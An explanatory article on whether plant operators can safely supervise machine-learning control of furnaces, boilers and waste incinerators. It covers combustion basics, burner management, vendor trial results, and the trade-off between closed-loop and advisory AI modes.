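# Can plant operators safely supervise AI control of furnaces and boilers?

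## How a furnace is controlled and what its operators do

An industrial furnace burns fuel in an enclosure to supply heat. A boiler uses the heat to make steam, a kiln uses it to bake cement or lime, and an incinerator uses it to destroy waste and usually to make steam as well. All of them need a combustion control system, which keeps fuel and air in the right proportion from minute to minute while meeting the demand for heat. Conventional control is automatic but fairly simple, and it leaves much of the work to the operators in the control room. Plant owners now hand some of that work to machine-learning models, programs that learn from a plant's past records how it responds to changes in fuel, air and feed.

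The safety of AI control depends partly on who can catch the model's errors. Some owners let the model adjust the furnace directly while an operator watches, and others let it only recommend changes. Some safety engineers prefer protection that doesn't depend on the operator's vigilance at all. Comparing these approaches requires some knowledge of what can go wrong with combustion and what equipment already protects against it.

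### Fuel and air

Methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, burns like this:

CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O

Burning one volume of methane takes two volumes of oxygen. Because air is only about a fifth oxygen, that means 9.57 volumes of air, or 17.24 kg of air for each kilogram of methane, according to *Combustion and Fuels*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and air-conditioning engineers. Engineers call this the stoichiometric amount. In a real furnace, some fuel would not meet enough oxygen to burn at this level, because the mixing is imperfect and the gas spends only a short time in the flame. Plants therefore supply excess air, meaning air beyond the stoichiometric amount. How much they need depends on how much the fuel and the flows vary and, according to ASHRAE, on how closely an operator supervises the equipment. Typical minimum levels in APTI's *Fundamentals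 of Combustion*, a US air-pollution training course, range from 5–15% for gas, oil and powdered coal to 30–75% for solid fuel or waste burned on a grate.

Operators infer excess air from the oxygen left in the flue gas, the gas that leaves the furnace. Suppose the burner receives (1 + e) times the air it needs. The needed part gives up all its oxygen and the extra part, e, keeps its 20.9%. If the dry flue gas fills about the same volume as the air did, an analyser will read O₂ = 20.9 × e / (1 + e). Solving for e gives the usual approximation:

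excess air = O₂ / (20.9 − O₂)

with O₂ in percent of dry flue gas. A reading of 3% gives 3 / 17.9 = 0.168, or about 17% excess air.

APTI calls this a definition, not a rigorous derivation, and it gives a slightly high result for methane. Burning one volume of methane in 9.52 volumes of air (taken as 21% oxygen) leaves only 8.52 volumes of dry gas, so oxygen from any excess air makes up a larger share of it. The formula in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *MEASUR-Tools-Suite*, a set of energy calculations for factories, accounts for this reduction in volume and gives about 15%. The US Department of Energy's *Improve Your Boiler's Combustion Efficiency* (2012) gives the same figure for natural gas.

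Too much air wastes heat because the fan pushes in cold nitrogen, which leaves through the stack hot. With flue gas 400°F (about 220°C) hotter than the incoming air, the Advanced Manufacturing Office puts efficiency at 80.4% when the flue gas holds 3% oxygen and 75.6% when it holds 10%. Cutting oxygen from 3% to 2% on an already well-tuned boiler gains much less, raising efficiency from 80.4% to 80.8%. On the Office's example boiler, which burns $4 million of gas a year, that saves roughly $20,000 a year.

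Too little air leaves carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel. Cross Company's *How Do Burner Combustion Control Systems Work?* warns that these can collect in the furnace or its ducts, mix with air later and explode. Methane at ordinary temperature burns only when it makes up between 5% and 15% of its mixture with air, so a richer pocket can remain unlit until fresh air dilutes it. Unburnt fuel may also ignite downstream of the burners (afterburning), in equipment not designed to contain a fire.

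Excess air thus provides a safety margin, although it also wastes fuel. The *Combustion Process Control Technical Review* (2013), written by the consultancy Industrial Systems and Control for the control-system vendor Emerson, lists equipment faults, loss of the oxygen measurement and fast swings in load as the hazards this margin guards against. An optimiser that saves fuel by lowering oxygen reduces the margin.

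This need not be reckless, since better control can reduce the margin of excess air a plant needs. Carpenter, Schmidt and Kissock, in *Common Boiler Excess Air Trends and Strategies to Optimize Efficiency* (2008), measured excess air in boilers where one mechanical shaft moves both the fuel valve and the air damper. At a candle factory, it rose from 24% at full fire to 85% at one-fifth fire. In a boiler with separate motors for fuel and air, it stayed between 16% and 38%. Mechanical linkages drift out of tune, so technicians may set them to supply extra air, and a system that drifts less needs less of it.

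### Controllers, optimiser and burner management

Basic controllers are the lowest level of the control system. Each compares a measurement with a setpoint, or target value, and moves a valve or damper to reduce the difference. On a steam boiler, a pressure controller computes a firing demand between 0 and 100%, and the fuel and air controllers follow it.

Fuel and air must not follow the firing demand independently, though. If fuel rises faster than air, or air falls faster than fuel, the furnace runs short of air for a while. Nearly every large gas or oil burner avoids this with cross-limiting, which the control engineers Houtz and Cooper explain. The two flow signals are scaled so that 60% air is the right amount for 60% fuel. The air setpoint is then the larger of the firing demand and the actual fuel flow, and the fuel setpoint is the smaller of the firing demand and the actual air flow.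 If demand jumps from 60% to 70%, the air setpoint goes to 70% at once, but the fuel setpoint stays at 60% until the measured air flow starts to rise, and then rises with it. When demand drops back, fuel falls first and air follows. If a fan weakens and air flow falls to 50%, the fuel setpoint also falls to 50%, even if demand is higher.

A slower loop, oxygen trim, corrects the ratio using the flue-gas analyser. Analysers fail more often than the other components, so Houtz and Cooper advise limiting how far the trim can adjust the air, and Cross Company gives the usual limit as 10% to 20% of the air. The choice within that range can determine whether the furnace gets enough air. If a furnace is running at 15% excess air and its analyser fails and reads falsely high, the trim cuts the air. A 10% cut leaves 1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035 times the air needed, which is barely enough, but a 20% cut leaves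 only 0.92 times. The same arithmetic applies to any limit that engineers put on a learned model's corrections.

The optimiser sits above the basic controllers and moves their setpoints. For a long time this was mostly a person. Industrial Systems and Control says that optimising fuel use and efficiency traditionally relied on manual intervention, on top of setpoints that engineers had worked out in advance. Software for the job is also decades old. *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Application for Optimal Control* (2024), a survey of research on waste incineration, traces fuzzy logic in incinerator control back to 1989 and neural networks to 1993.

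*Real-Time Boiler Control Optimization with Machine Learning* (Ding and Shi, 2019) describes an optimiser trained on more than 13,000 records from a coal-fired power station. The records were taken about every seven minutes, and each holds 49 values, such as furnace temperatures in six zones, coal feed rates and throttle openings. Ding and Shi used them to train a model that predicts the temperatures and the flue-gas oxygen. At each step, a second program searches within fixed bounds for the settings with the best predicted score. Settings score higher when the predicted temperatures are high and even and the predicted oxygen is low. The optimised settings cut average oxygen by 38.6%, but this figure is based on recorded data and the model's own predictions, not a test on a live furnace. Ding and Shi also note that hidden factors, such as a change in coal quality or a restart, bias the predictions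 for a time.

Owners usually connect a model at this middle level and send its output to the basic controllers as a setpoint or a correction. In the incinerator system described in Kawasaki's *Labor-Saving Technologies for Municipal Waste Treatment Facilities and Recycling Facilities* (2024), the model corrects the existing automatic combustion control, and the plant can set a separate range for each control the model may adjust. Where a plant has cross-limiting, it still acts between the model's output and the valves. A model that set valve positions directly would bypass it. Learned models are also used to estimate quantities that instruments cannot easily measure, which *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) describes as their most widespread use in industry. Such an estimate does not control anything by itself, but its errors affect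 the furnace if a controller or an operator acts on it.

An AI model normally has no control over the burner management system, a separate safety system that permits burners to light and cuts off the fuel in dangerous conditions but does not control how efficiently the furnace burns. ABB's *Why High Integrity can be used in Burner Management System Applications* points out that the system's definition in NFPA 85, the US boiler code, matches that of a safety instrumented system, the general term for sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state independently of normal control. Emerson's *Modern Burner Management Control and Optimization* says the system traditionally has its own controllers, logic and user access, plus hardwired buttons, typically one in the control room and one in the field, that let an operator cut all fuel.

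Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Control of power boilers* lists the conditions that must stop the fire whether control is automatic or manual:

- loss of combustion air or of flame
- abnormal furnace pressure
- low water
- fuel pressure too high or too low
- a fault in the steam or air that atomises oil
- excessive temperature or steam pressure

Flue-gas oxygen and carbon monoxide are not on that list. A furnace that drifts toward too little air while its flame stays lit and its fans keep turning could run for some time without setting off any of these trips. During that time, the combustion control and whoever is watching it must catch and correct the problem.

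A trip can also damage the boiler. When the fuel stops, the flame collapses violently, and Power Magazine warns of wear on the boiler and a real danger of implosion as the furnace pressure drops.

### What operators do

The board operator runs the plant from the control room screens. The field operator works at the equipment, lighting burners, turning valves, and checking pumps and fans.

In steady running on a gas-fired boiler, the board operator does little to control the flame. Cross Company recommends that, while the oxygen trim loop is in automatic, operators be able to switch it to manual but not choose its setpoint. Most of the work is watching trends and alarms and sharing load among boilers. Houtz and Cooper give the example of a boiler with cracked firebrick. The operator can subtract 15% from its firing demand, so that it never exceeds 85%, or put it in manual at a constant rate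 and let the other boilers handle the swings in demand. The control system has no data on the cracked brick, so a person has to make this sort of judgement.

Field operators supply information that the control screens don't show. According to the 2024 incineration overview, inspectors in hot, noisy incinerator buildings can judge whether equipment is running normally only by listening to it. Between January and March 2021, Kawasaki staff took over an incinerator from a remote room. They had the same control screens and camera pictures as the plant's own control room but couldn't see the state of each machine in the machine room, so they ran the plant jointly with people on site.

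Everyone has more to do during start-up. The burner management system first requires a purge, in which air blows through the furnace for 30 seconds to 5 minutes to clear out leftover fuel. Fuel and air then go to a low setting for ignition. With most types of igniter, a flame must appear within 4 seconds or the fuel shuts off again. Once the flame is steady, the system lets the combustion control vary the firing rate, and the board operator switches the control loops to automatic in a fixed order, air before fuel. At plants where people still light burners by hand, a field operator stands at the burner throughout.

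In an upset, the board operator has to work out what is wrong and then decide whether to let the automatic system recover or to take over, which means switching to manual control or shutting down. Switching to manual is easy because engineers configure the control loops so that the change does not jolt the boiler. Knowing when to switch, and what to do next, is harder. Operators do take automation out of service when it visibly malfunctions. After modifications to cut emissions at a 495 MW power station unit in Kentucky, steam pressure swung by 200 psi (about 14 bar) in either direction under automatic control, and Power Magazine reports that the operators were constantly taking the boiler off automatic load dispatch. If a model is wrong but does not make the pressure swing, operators do not get that cue.

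After a trip, somebody must find and correct the cause before resetting the system by hand.

### Why waste has needed more manual correction than gas

The basic controllers calculate heat from fuel flow, a conversion Cross Company describes as multiplication by a constant. This assumes that the fuel's heat content doesn't change, which is fair for natural gas. In the US government's monthly figures, published in EIA's *Heating value of natural gas consumed, by state, 2023-2025* (2025), the national average stays between 1,033 and 1,040 Btu per cubic foot for more than two years, a spread of under 1%. The gas reaching a single plant can vary more than the national average, and Industrial Systems and Control say that gas can vary by as much as 10% either way over time. Even so, gas arrives well mixed through a metered pipe.

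One crane grab of household waste may hold dry cardboard and the next wet food scraps, and moisture strongly affects how much heat a load gives. Kawasaki shows a map of a single waste pit, made with a near-infrared camera, in which a moisture index ranges from 31.6 to 47.3. Before such cameras, nobody could measure the properties of the waste in the pit, so crane operators mixed it according to its colour and how heavy it felt in the grab.

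The controller can measure how much waste is going in, but not how much heat it will release. The heat affects the furnace temperature, oxygen reading and steam flow only after the waste has dried and caught fire on the grate. When a wet load follows a dry one, the air supply and grate speed need to change, but an automatic system that reacts to steam flow reacts late. Experienced operators anticipate the change by watching the pit and the flames, and they correct the automatic control by hand. Kawasaki calls these operators indispensable to stable running and expects them to become hard to recruit as Japan's workforce shrinks.

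That explains much of the interest in AI for incinerators. To reduce operators' workload, Kawasaki trains a model on process data, combustion images and the history of operators' manual corrections. When conditions resemble past ones in which an operator stepped in, the model recommends what the operator did then.

### Who makes each move

In advisory mode, the model recommends a change and an operator decides whether to make it. In closed-loop mode, the model changes the plant directly, without an operator approving each change. Kawasaki offers both in one product. Its "guidance mode" displays which control to adjust and in which direction, while its "AI correction mode" applies the correction automatically, within the range the plant has set. At one Japanese incinerator, the automatic version and an automatic waste crane ran for two weeks with no need for manual operation. Kawasaki now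 has operators in a remote room around the clock to support this kind of operation.

The mode does not determine how much the operator is involved. When an operator must approve each move, a recommendation that nobody attends to changes nothing, though the furnace may go without a change it needs. When an operator monitors a closed loop and can intervene, every move takes effect unless somebody notices a reason to stop it. An operator may also be busy elsewhere until an alarm sounds. The software can be identical in the last two cases, and a company can describe both as human supervision, but an operator who waits for an alarm can catch only the errors that an engineer foresaw and set a limit for. Supervision can also weaken in advisory mode if the operator accepts every recommendation without looking at the plant.

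### Safe against what, and compared with what

Operating a furnace or boiler safely means controlling several hazards, and a given control arrangement may handle one well and another badly. The most serious is an explosion of unburnt fuel. Afterburning can wreck ducts and filters. Uneven temperatures can burst boiler tubes, a failure Ding and Shi describe as frequent. Carbon monoxide can poison people nearby. Burner management reacts to a lost flame within seconds, but an operator who can see a slow drift toward too little air may have many minutes to act.

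The choice of comparison matters just as much. A review by Industrial Systems and Control found that in some cases more than 30% of control loops at conventional plants ran in manual, though a company that sells the remedy commissioned the review, so the figure should be treated with some caution. The realistic alternative to a supervised model might be a veteran correcting the fire by hand, a novice doing so at a plant that cannot hire veterans, or the same model in advisory mode. Burner management provides protection in all of these arrangements, including the supervised model, so it is not a reason to prefer one over another.

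The question is whether a board operator supervising a learned model will catch its errors early enough and often enough that explosions, afterburning, burst tubes and carbon monoxide are no more likely than they would be without the model. The comparison is with the same plant, with ordinary burner management in both cases, run by the crew it would actually have without the model.

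## The view that AI can run the furnace under an operator's supervision

Companies that build waste incinerators, most of them Japanese, make the fullest case for letting a model control the fire directly. A waste fire needs frequent correction by someone who can judge how it is burning, and plants struggle to hire people with that skill. The builders argue that a model can make the same corrections more regularly, so that the furnace burns more steadily, while an operator stays on hand to handle what the model can't.

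### Scarce operators and uneven corrections

*第46回優秀環境装置*, JFE Engineering's write-up of an award-winning incinerator it built, explains that operators who corrected the waste fire by hand each relied on personal experience, so their criteria varied and some corrections came late. Uniper, a German energy company, says that one operator at a waste or biomass plant often looks after several units at once.

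Better recruitment would help, but few candidates are available. In *Examples of DX initiatives Waste-to-Energy plants*, Kanadevia, the builder formerly called Hitachi Zosen, reports that operators of any kind are hard to find and that people skilled in burning waste are even harder to find.

The builders also have a financial interest in automation. Kojima and Suzuki (2021), in *Automated Incinerator Operation Technology for Waste to Energy Plants*, explain that most new Japanese plants come with a contract under which the builder also runs the plant for about 20 years and so pays the wages. JFE puts the labour cost of its automated incinerator at 60% of that of the older type, and expects to recover the extra purchase price within two years. Such a company has good reason to avoid damaging the furnace, but it also saves money by employing fewer operators.

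*AI Remote Monitoring and Operational Support System MaiDAS®* (Terasawa, Suzuki and colleagues, 2022) presents Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' system as a way to make operation steadier by removing differences between individual operators. Some of this benefit may not require machine learning, since Valmet (2023), a supplier of control systems, says its advanced process control closes the experience gap between operators and reduces differences between shifts.

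The safety argument is that a steadier fire should spend less time short of air, and a novice on night shift should need a veteran's judgement less often. Closed-loop control also keeps working when the operator is busy with another furnace. The protective equipment stays in place too. Uniper, for example, built its neural network into the plant's control system and left all the safety systems undisturbed.

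### How past corrections become automatic ones

Kawasaki uses two programs to imitate its operators. The plant sends its data over a private network to the company's remote monitoring system, where a "learning AI" links process measurements and pictures of the fire to the manual operations logged at the time. A "predictive AI" then compares the latest data with those patterns and, when it finds a match, outputs the corresponding operation. The learning AI can rebuild the model as new data arrive.

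In AI correction mode, the recommendation becomes a correction to one setting, such as air flow or grate speed, and the automatic combustion control includes it in its calculation. Suppose the automatic control calculates an air flow of 100 units and the model recommends 8 more. If the plant limits air flow corrections to 5 units either way, the air flow rises only to 105. The plant sets these limits in its on-site control system, although the model runs elsewhere.

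This method captures knowledge that veteran operators may find hard to put into words, but it also copies their bad habits. If operators usually reacted late to a wet load, a system that imitates them accurately will also react late.

Uniper trained its network on data from the plant's best operator. The network takes in 24 measurements over an 80-minute window and adjusts 12 controls, including dampers. JFE's engineers instead analysed records of manual interventions to find the situations that conventional control could not handle, then wrote these into a program as fixed conditions for action. Learned image analysis scores how well the fire appears to be burning, and the program combines that score with process data to adjust the waste feed, the grate and two air flows. Fixed conditions have the advantage that engineers can read and challenge them.

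Hitachi Zosen relies more on prediction. One model assesses the state of the fire every minute and adjusts the waste feed. Another estimates every 30 seconds how likely combustion is to deteriorate in the next few minutes to tens of minutes, and adjusts feed and air to prevent it. In a 2021 press release, *清掃工場のビッグデータを活用し、高度な最適運転管理を実現*, the company compares the first model to a self-driving car's steering and speed control and the second to its emergency brake. The brake comparison could mislead, because the second model works through the ordinary combustion control and cannot replace a safety instrumented system that cuts off the fuel.

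Kawasaki's program learns from operators' past corrections, so in a situation unlike any in its log it has no operation to recommend, and the conventional control carries on alone. That is a fairly safe way to fail, but the operator gets no warning, because the program also recommends nothing when all is well. The log also records only what people did at the controls, so it omits a crane operator's hunch about a load or a field operator's trip to listen to a fan. And as the model takes over, operators add fewer new examples, so the human skill in the data gets older while the waste keeps changing.

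### Results from waste plants

The best-designed of the published trials took place at the Suginami incinerator in Tokyo, which has two furnaces of 300 tonnes a day. 西原, 小浦 and colleagues (2021), in *AI技術を活用したごみ焼却施設の安定操炉と省力化の実現*, describe how Hitachi Zosen ran its two models on one furnace, switched them off, and switched them on again. They counted manual interventions on 25 controls, mainly for waste feed and combustion air. They also counted the minutes of "combustion deterioration", when steam was more than 10% below its setpoint, the furnace was below 850°C, or the burners had to come on.

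| Period at Suginami | Control | Manual interventions per day | Minutes of deterioration per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October to 1 December 2019 | conventional | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| 2 to 20 December 2019 | with AI | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 21 December 2019 to 6 January 2020 | conventional | 12.8 | 5.4 |
| 7 January to 5 February 2020 | with AI | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 45.5 days between September and December 2020 | conventional | 14.9 | 5.0 |
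| 16 November to 25 December 2020 | with AI | 4.7 | 0, leaving out a hopper blockage |

Both numbers fell when the models were switched on, rose when they were switched off and fell again when they were switched back on. A gradual change in the waste or the crew would be unlikely to produce that pattern. In the 2020 trial, the oxygen at the furnace outlet was almost the same with the models (3.4%) as without them (3.3%), so the steadier operation did not come from a change in excess air. The furnace twice ran for more than two weeks without manual intervention, which Hitachi Zosen calls fully automatic operation. The term covers only the 25 controls, so a day could still count if an operator spent the whole shift dealing with other equipment.

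The company's best-known figure comes from a later trial at an incinerator in Mito, where manual interventions fell by 86.4%, from 55.9 to 7.6 a day (伊瀬, 西原 and colleagues, 2023, *ごみ焼却発電施設の更なる安定操炉の実現*). The time that steam spent more than 8% below its setpoint fell from 25.5 to 10.7 minutes a day. The engineers had added two models to the earlier system. One corrects the feed when the layer of waste on the grate becomes abnormal, and the other predicts from video what the fire will look like in five minutes. The trial covered about 73 days between November 2022 and February 2023, but the comparison uses about 21 of those days and about 20 days from the same season a year earlier, which the engineers chose to match heating value and steam output.

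Percentages like these are a poor guide to what other plants can expect. With AI, the Mito crew still intervened 7.6 times a day, about as often as the Suginami crew had without it in autumn 2019 (8.3 times). Mito's operators had intervened far more often before AI, perhaps because their waste was worse, their conventional control was poorly tuned or they liked to adjust things.

Mitsubishi has gone from short tests to permanent use. *Approach to Highly Automated Operation Using AI Remote Monitoring* (Kato, Terasawa and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-day test with the City of Yokohama. *Labor Savings Achieved through Application of MaiDAS®* (Hino, Chiba and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2024 the company's system was running all four incinerators at a large plant outside Japan. Manual operations fell by about 76%, and the system controlled steam flow and flue-gas concentrations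 at least as well as operators had by hand. In January 2025, three months after the start, the plant went down to one operator per shift.

Mitsubishi's system was in control for 94% of operating hours. For a furnace that runs 8,000 hours a year, the other 6% comes to 480 hours. The percentage alone doesn't show why the system wasn't in control during those hours. If they were planned software maintenance, they hardly matter. If they were upsets that forced the crew to take over, they were when the plant, which now has one operator on shift, most needed people.

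JFE compared one month before automation with one month after at its Shinden plant in Niigata. Average carbon monoxide in the stack fell from 2.7 ppm in July 2018 to 1.3 ppm in July 2019, and the plant used about 30% less ammonia to keep nitrogen oxides at the same level. Everyday combustion improved, but monthly averages reveal little about brief, dangerous episodes. One minute at 1,000 ppm would raise either average by only about 0.02 ppm. JFE began selling the system as BRA-ING in July 2020, and Kojima (2021), in *Automatic plant operation utilizing AI and big data analysis in waste-to-energy plants*, counted six plants using it.

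Uniper has the longest run, with 26 months and more than 18,000 operating hours at a German waste plant. It reports steadier steam and a 30% cut in oxygen. It doesn't give the starting level, but a cut from 7% to 4.9%, for example, would reduce excess air from about 50% to about 31%. Even if steadier control justifies the smaller margin of excess air, the efficiency gain and the safety claim need separate evidence.

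Kawasaki's two-week trial without manual operation at the Chita plant adds little to these results by itself. The trial was short, and the automatic crane may have helped, since better-mixed waste would make the fire easier for any controller to manage. An automatic crane may also have helped in 西原 and colleagues' 2020 trial, since Hitachi Zosen was testing one at Suginami during part of it.

### Reinforcement learning in other kinds of plant

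Yokogawa, a Japanese control-system company, has closed-loop AI at two plants often cited in this discussion. The AI there controls distillation and gas treatment, not combustion. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually chooses more of the actions that score well. Yokogawa trains it on a simulator, so its early mistakes don't affect the real plant.

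At ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI controller works two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to move the valves by hand because conventional controllers had failed to hold the liquid level steady while making good use of waste heat. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the AI was introduced in stages. After training on the simulator, it first proposed valve positions, which operators typed in themselves. It then controlled the valves directly for 35 days in early 2022. The plant can stop the AI and return to normal control, and has separate safety instrumentation.

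Yokogawa (2023) then announced almost a year of stable running, with 40% less steam used than under manual control and no manual input needed from operators. As proof of robustness, it said that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. In the company's other account, a new version of the model started up after that shutdown. Both statements may be true in some sense, but the difference matters for judging whether a model can keep working after its plant changes.

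At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several such controllers jointly run the removal of acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases). It also reports a significant decrease in manual intervention but gives no number. A detailed evaluation was still going on in October 2025.

Waste plants have also used reinforcement learning, though for a less hazardous task than feeding the fire. Hitachi Zosen's *日立造船と日立ハイテクがごみ焼却発電施設でAI制御による長期運転に成功* (2023) reports a 90-day run in which a model trained entirely on past operating data controlled the temperature of superheated steam.

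The ENEOS example is mainly useful for furnaces as a sequence for introducing AI, first in a simulator, then as an adviser, and then in direct control with a way to revert. Good control of a liquid level is weak evidence that AI can control a fire whose fuel changes with every crane load.

### Better control or less checking

Nearly all these results come from the companies that sell the systems, and most of them lean on the number of manual interventions. That number mixes several things together:

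interventions = corrections needed × share the operator makes + corrections nobody needed

A good model reduces the number of corrections a furnace needs, and it may also stop operators from making unnecessary adjustments. But the number of interventions also falls if operators stop checking. Suppose a furnace needed 60 corrections a day and its operators made 93% of them, which gives about 56 interventions, as at Mito before the AI. If a model cut the corrections needed to eight and operators stayed as alert as before, they would intervene between seven and eight times a day. They would intervene about as often if the model only halved the corrections needed to 30 and they made a quarter of them.

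For everyday combustion, the other measurements favour the builders' explanation. Steam at Mito sagged less often, when it would have sagged more often if operators had merely stopped correcting an equally troublesome fire. Carbon monoxide in the flue gas also exceeded 100 ppm 92.7% less often than in the previous year's comparison period, and deterioration minutes fell at Suginami. These results are hard to explain by inattention, and the claim that these models usually control waste fires better than conventional control plus manual correction looks well supported.

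This evidence does not show whether the operator would catch a serious error. Suginami's definition of deterioration covers a fire that is too weak or too cold. A hot fire with plenty of steam but too little air would not count unless it also met one of the three conditions, even though a shortage of air leads to unburnt gas and afterburning. Mito's carbon monoxide figure is a closer measure of that danger, but it covers only three weeks.

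Three weeks is far too short to show how often rare events happen. If serious events occur at random and none occurs in *T* days, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* per day, at 95% confidence. For example, 73 days without a serious event would be compatible with a rate of up to about 15 a year. Uniper's 18,000 hours, if also free of serious events, would lower the limit to about one and a half a year, which is still much too high for something that could destroy a boiler.

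A low intervention count can also mean that operators had doubts but did not act on them. During the 35-day run at ENEOS Materials, operators called a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The AI turned out to be doing well, but an operator who has to ask permission loses time, and each of those calls would have appeared in the records as an hour without intervention. Staff later told Yokogawa that the operators now feel comfortable and that the model's reliability is 100%. Staff would say the same whether the operators' trust was justified or a result of automation complacency. Experiments on monitoring and takeover can distinguish the two better than testimonials can.

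西原 and colleagues left the hopper blockage at Suginami on 21 November 2020 out of the deterioration figure. That is fair for judging combustion control, since the cause lay in the feed hopper, but the blockage may have been the most useful event of the trial for judging supervision. They don't report who noticed it, how long that took, what the models were doing to the feed and air in the meantime, or whether the operator switched them off.

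A plant that wanted to show that its supervision works would need to publish records of this kind:

- trips per thousand operating hours, with their causes and the model's last corrections before each one
- near misses, such as spells of low oxygen or high carbon monoxide that ended without a trip, and whether the model, an alarm or a person ended them
- takeovers, with the time from the first abnormal reading to the operator's first action, including those that came too late or made things worse
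- errors by the model that nobody caught at the time and that engineers found afterwards in the data

The last item would distinguish good control from poor checking. A count of ten interventions could reflect excellent supervision if the model made ten errors, or poor supervision if it made a hundred. Trip rates also matter, but they need to be compared with the same plant's rates before the model was installed, because burner management will stop some bad fires whoever is supervising.

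None of the builders appears to have published such records for a furnace under closed-loop AI. Hitachi Zosen came closest at Mito, where its engineers counted the times the earlier model failed to react when it should have and found none in 0.9 days of running. 伊瀬 and colleagues say they built a better version because the earlier model occasionally misjudged the fire when the waste changed suddenly or lay unevenly on the grate.

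Supervision is shrinking. Kawasaki keeps people watching Chita from a remote room around the clock, and Mitsubishi's plant keeps one operator per shift. JFE has aimed for even less. In Lokmat Times' *Japanese company JFE Engineering develops autonomous garbage incinerator* (2020), JFE engineer Shirou Tabe describes a system that "renders the central control room unmanned", and the company's award write-up lists the end of routine monitoring among the savings. The builders rely on an operator who can step in to make their safety case, but much of their business case comes from paying for fewer operators. Minimum staffing and tighter limits on the model's corrections could resolve this conflict, though they would reduce the savings.

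## The view that AI should advise and the operator should act

An operator supervising closed-loop control sees the model's error only after the model has acted on it. In advisory mode, the operator reviews the model's recommendation before anything in the furnace changes. Some suppliers defend advisory mode as the right way to use AI in a control room, while others treat it as a trial period before the model takes over.

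### The case for advice

Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) states that "taking control away from operators introduces unnecessary risk." But the product Emerson is promoting gives a different kind of advice from a furnace optimiser. It answers operators' questions from manuals and past records, and checks the control computers for faults such as a full disk. Operators can usually tell when a search has returned the wrong page of a manual, but a wrong damper position is harder to spot, so success with manuals is weak support for AI advice about combustion. Emerson also calls fully autonomous operation a longer-term goal, so it seems to object only to handing over control now.

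The case for having AI advise furnace operators rather than act itself starts with what operators know that sensors don't show. A field operator may have just reported a sticking damper, or the plant may have switched to a different coal pile an hour ago. In cement kilns, even the main measurement is poor. In *AI Kiln Solution For Optimized Control*, the Siemens engineers Balakrishnan, Chandrashekara and Schoone explain that nobody can accurately measure the temperature of the sintering zone, where the cement minerals form, so kiln control depends heavily on expert knowledge. Engineers can write some of that knowledge into the software. *Domain Consistent Industrial Decarbonisation of Global Coal Power Plants* (2025) does this for a 660 MW coal-fired unit, using human guidance to set constraints so that the optimiser's solutions will work in a real plant. But constraints include only what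 people knew when they wrote them, while an operator who approves each move can also use what a field operator reported five minutes ago.

Approval also comes before any harm. If a closed-loop model wrongly cuts the air, the furnace immediately starts to run short, and the operator has to notice in time. If the model only recommends the cut, the operator can refuse it and the air supply doesn't change. The chance to refuse is most valuable for errors that engineers didn't foresee and so set no limits for. One likely source of such errors is a model that slowly goes out of date, which CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* names as a significant risk of using AI in industrial control. In advisory mode, operators can ignore an outdated model while engineers retrain it.

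Responsibility is clearer too, because one person decides on each change and the control system can log both the recommendation and the decision. The log can also provide evidence of how many of the model's errors operators catch, because engineers can investigate each rejected recommendation afterwards. The builders of closed-loop incinerators have not published that figure for their own models.

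### DeepThermal in coal-fired power stations

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the most detailed public example of AI advising furnace operators, a system installed at four large coal-fired power stations in China. Coal and air enter such a furnace at 20 to 48 points, and the crew sets 70 to 100 main controls. Combustion efficiency is usually between 90% and 94% already, but the paper estimates that another half a percentage point at a 600 MW unit would save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

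Nobody would allow reinforcement learning by trial and error on a working boiler, so DeepThermal uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from past records. For each plant, Zhan and colleagues took one to two years of data, with a record every 20 to 30 seconds, for a total of one to two million records. They condensed each record to 100 to 170 measurements and 30 to 50 controls.

They first used these records to train a simulator, a neural network that predicts what happens next from the plant's current state and control settings. It has three parts, for the coal mills, the fire and the steam circuit, and each passes its results to the next, as in the real plant. The simulator's typical error was about 40% of that of a standard network of the same type. No sensor supplies the coal chemistry, which is one of the inputs, so the display has a box where people can type it in.

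Zhan and colleagues then posed combustion as a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions in which each one affects the situation for the next. Its parts are:

- the state *s*: coal chemistry and sensor readings such as temperatures, pressures, and air and water flows
- the action *a*: the positions of valves, baffles and other controls
- the reward *r* = 0.8 × (efficiency score) + 0.2 × (score for reducing nitrogen oxides)
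- the cost *c*: penalties for breaking limits such as those on load, furnace pressure and temperature, with weights that experts chose

A policy π is a rule that picks an action for every state. Training looks for the policy that solves

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ *l*

where R and C are the expected totals of reward and cost, with later steps counting for less, and *l* is the cost allowed. To enforce the limit, the training program subtracts λ × (cost − *l*) from the policy's score and raises λ whenever the cost is above *l*.

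This constraint limits the average cost. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 99 situations out of 100 and 50 in the other one. Its average cost is 0.5, which satisfies a limit of 1 even if that one situation is dangerous. Zhan and colleagues don't name carbon monoxide or a minimum oxygen level among the constraints. The training discourages bad settings but doesn't rule any out, which is a good reason to have somebody check the policy's settings.

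The simulator creates another problem. If it wrongly predicts that starving one corner of the furnace of air gives excellent efficiency, a policy trained on it will learn to starve that corner. DeepThermal has two filters against this. One adds small random changes to the simulator's inputs and discards the simulated step if the predictions scatter too widely. The other estimates how common that combination of state and action is in the plant's records. If its density *p* is below a threshold *l*ₚ, the reward shrinks to

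r / (1 + κ(*l*ₚ − *p*))

where κ sets how severe the penalty is. With κ = 5, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The policy therefore has little to gain from settings that the plant's operators rarely used, though it can still learn combinations somewhat better than theirs.

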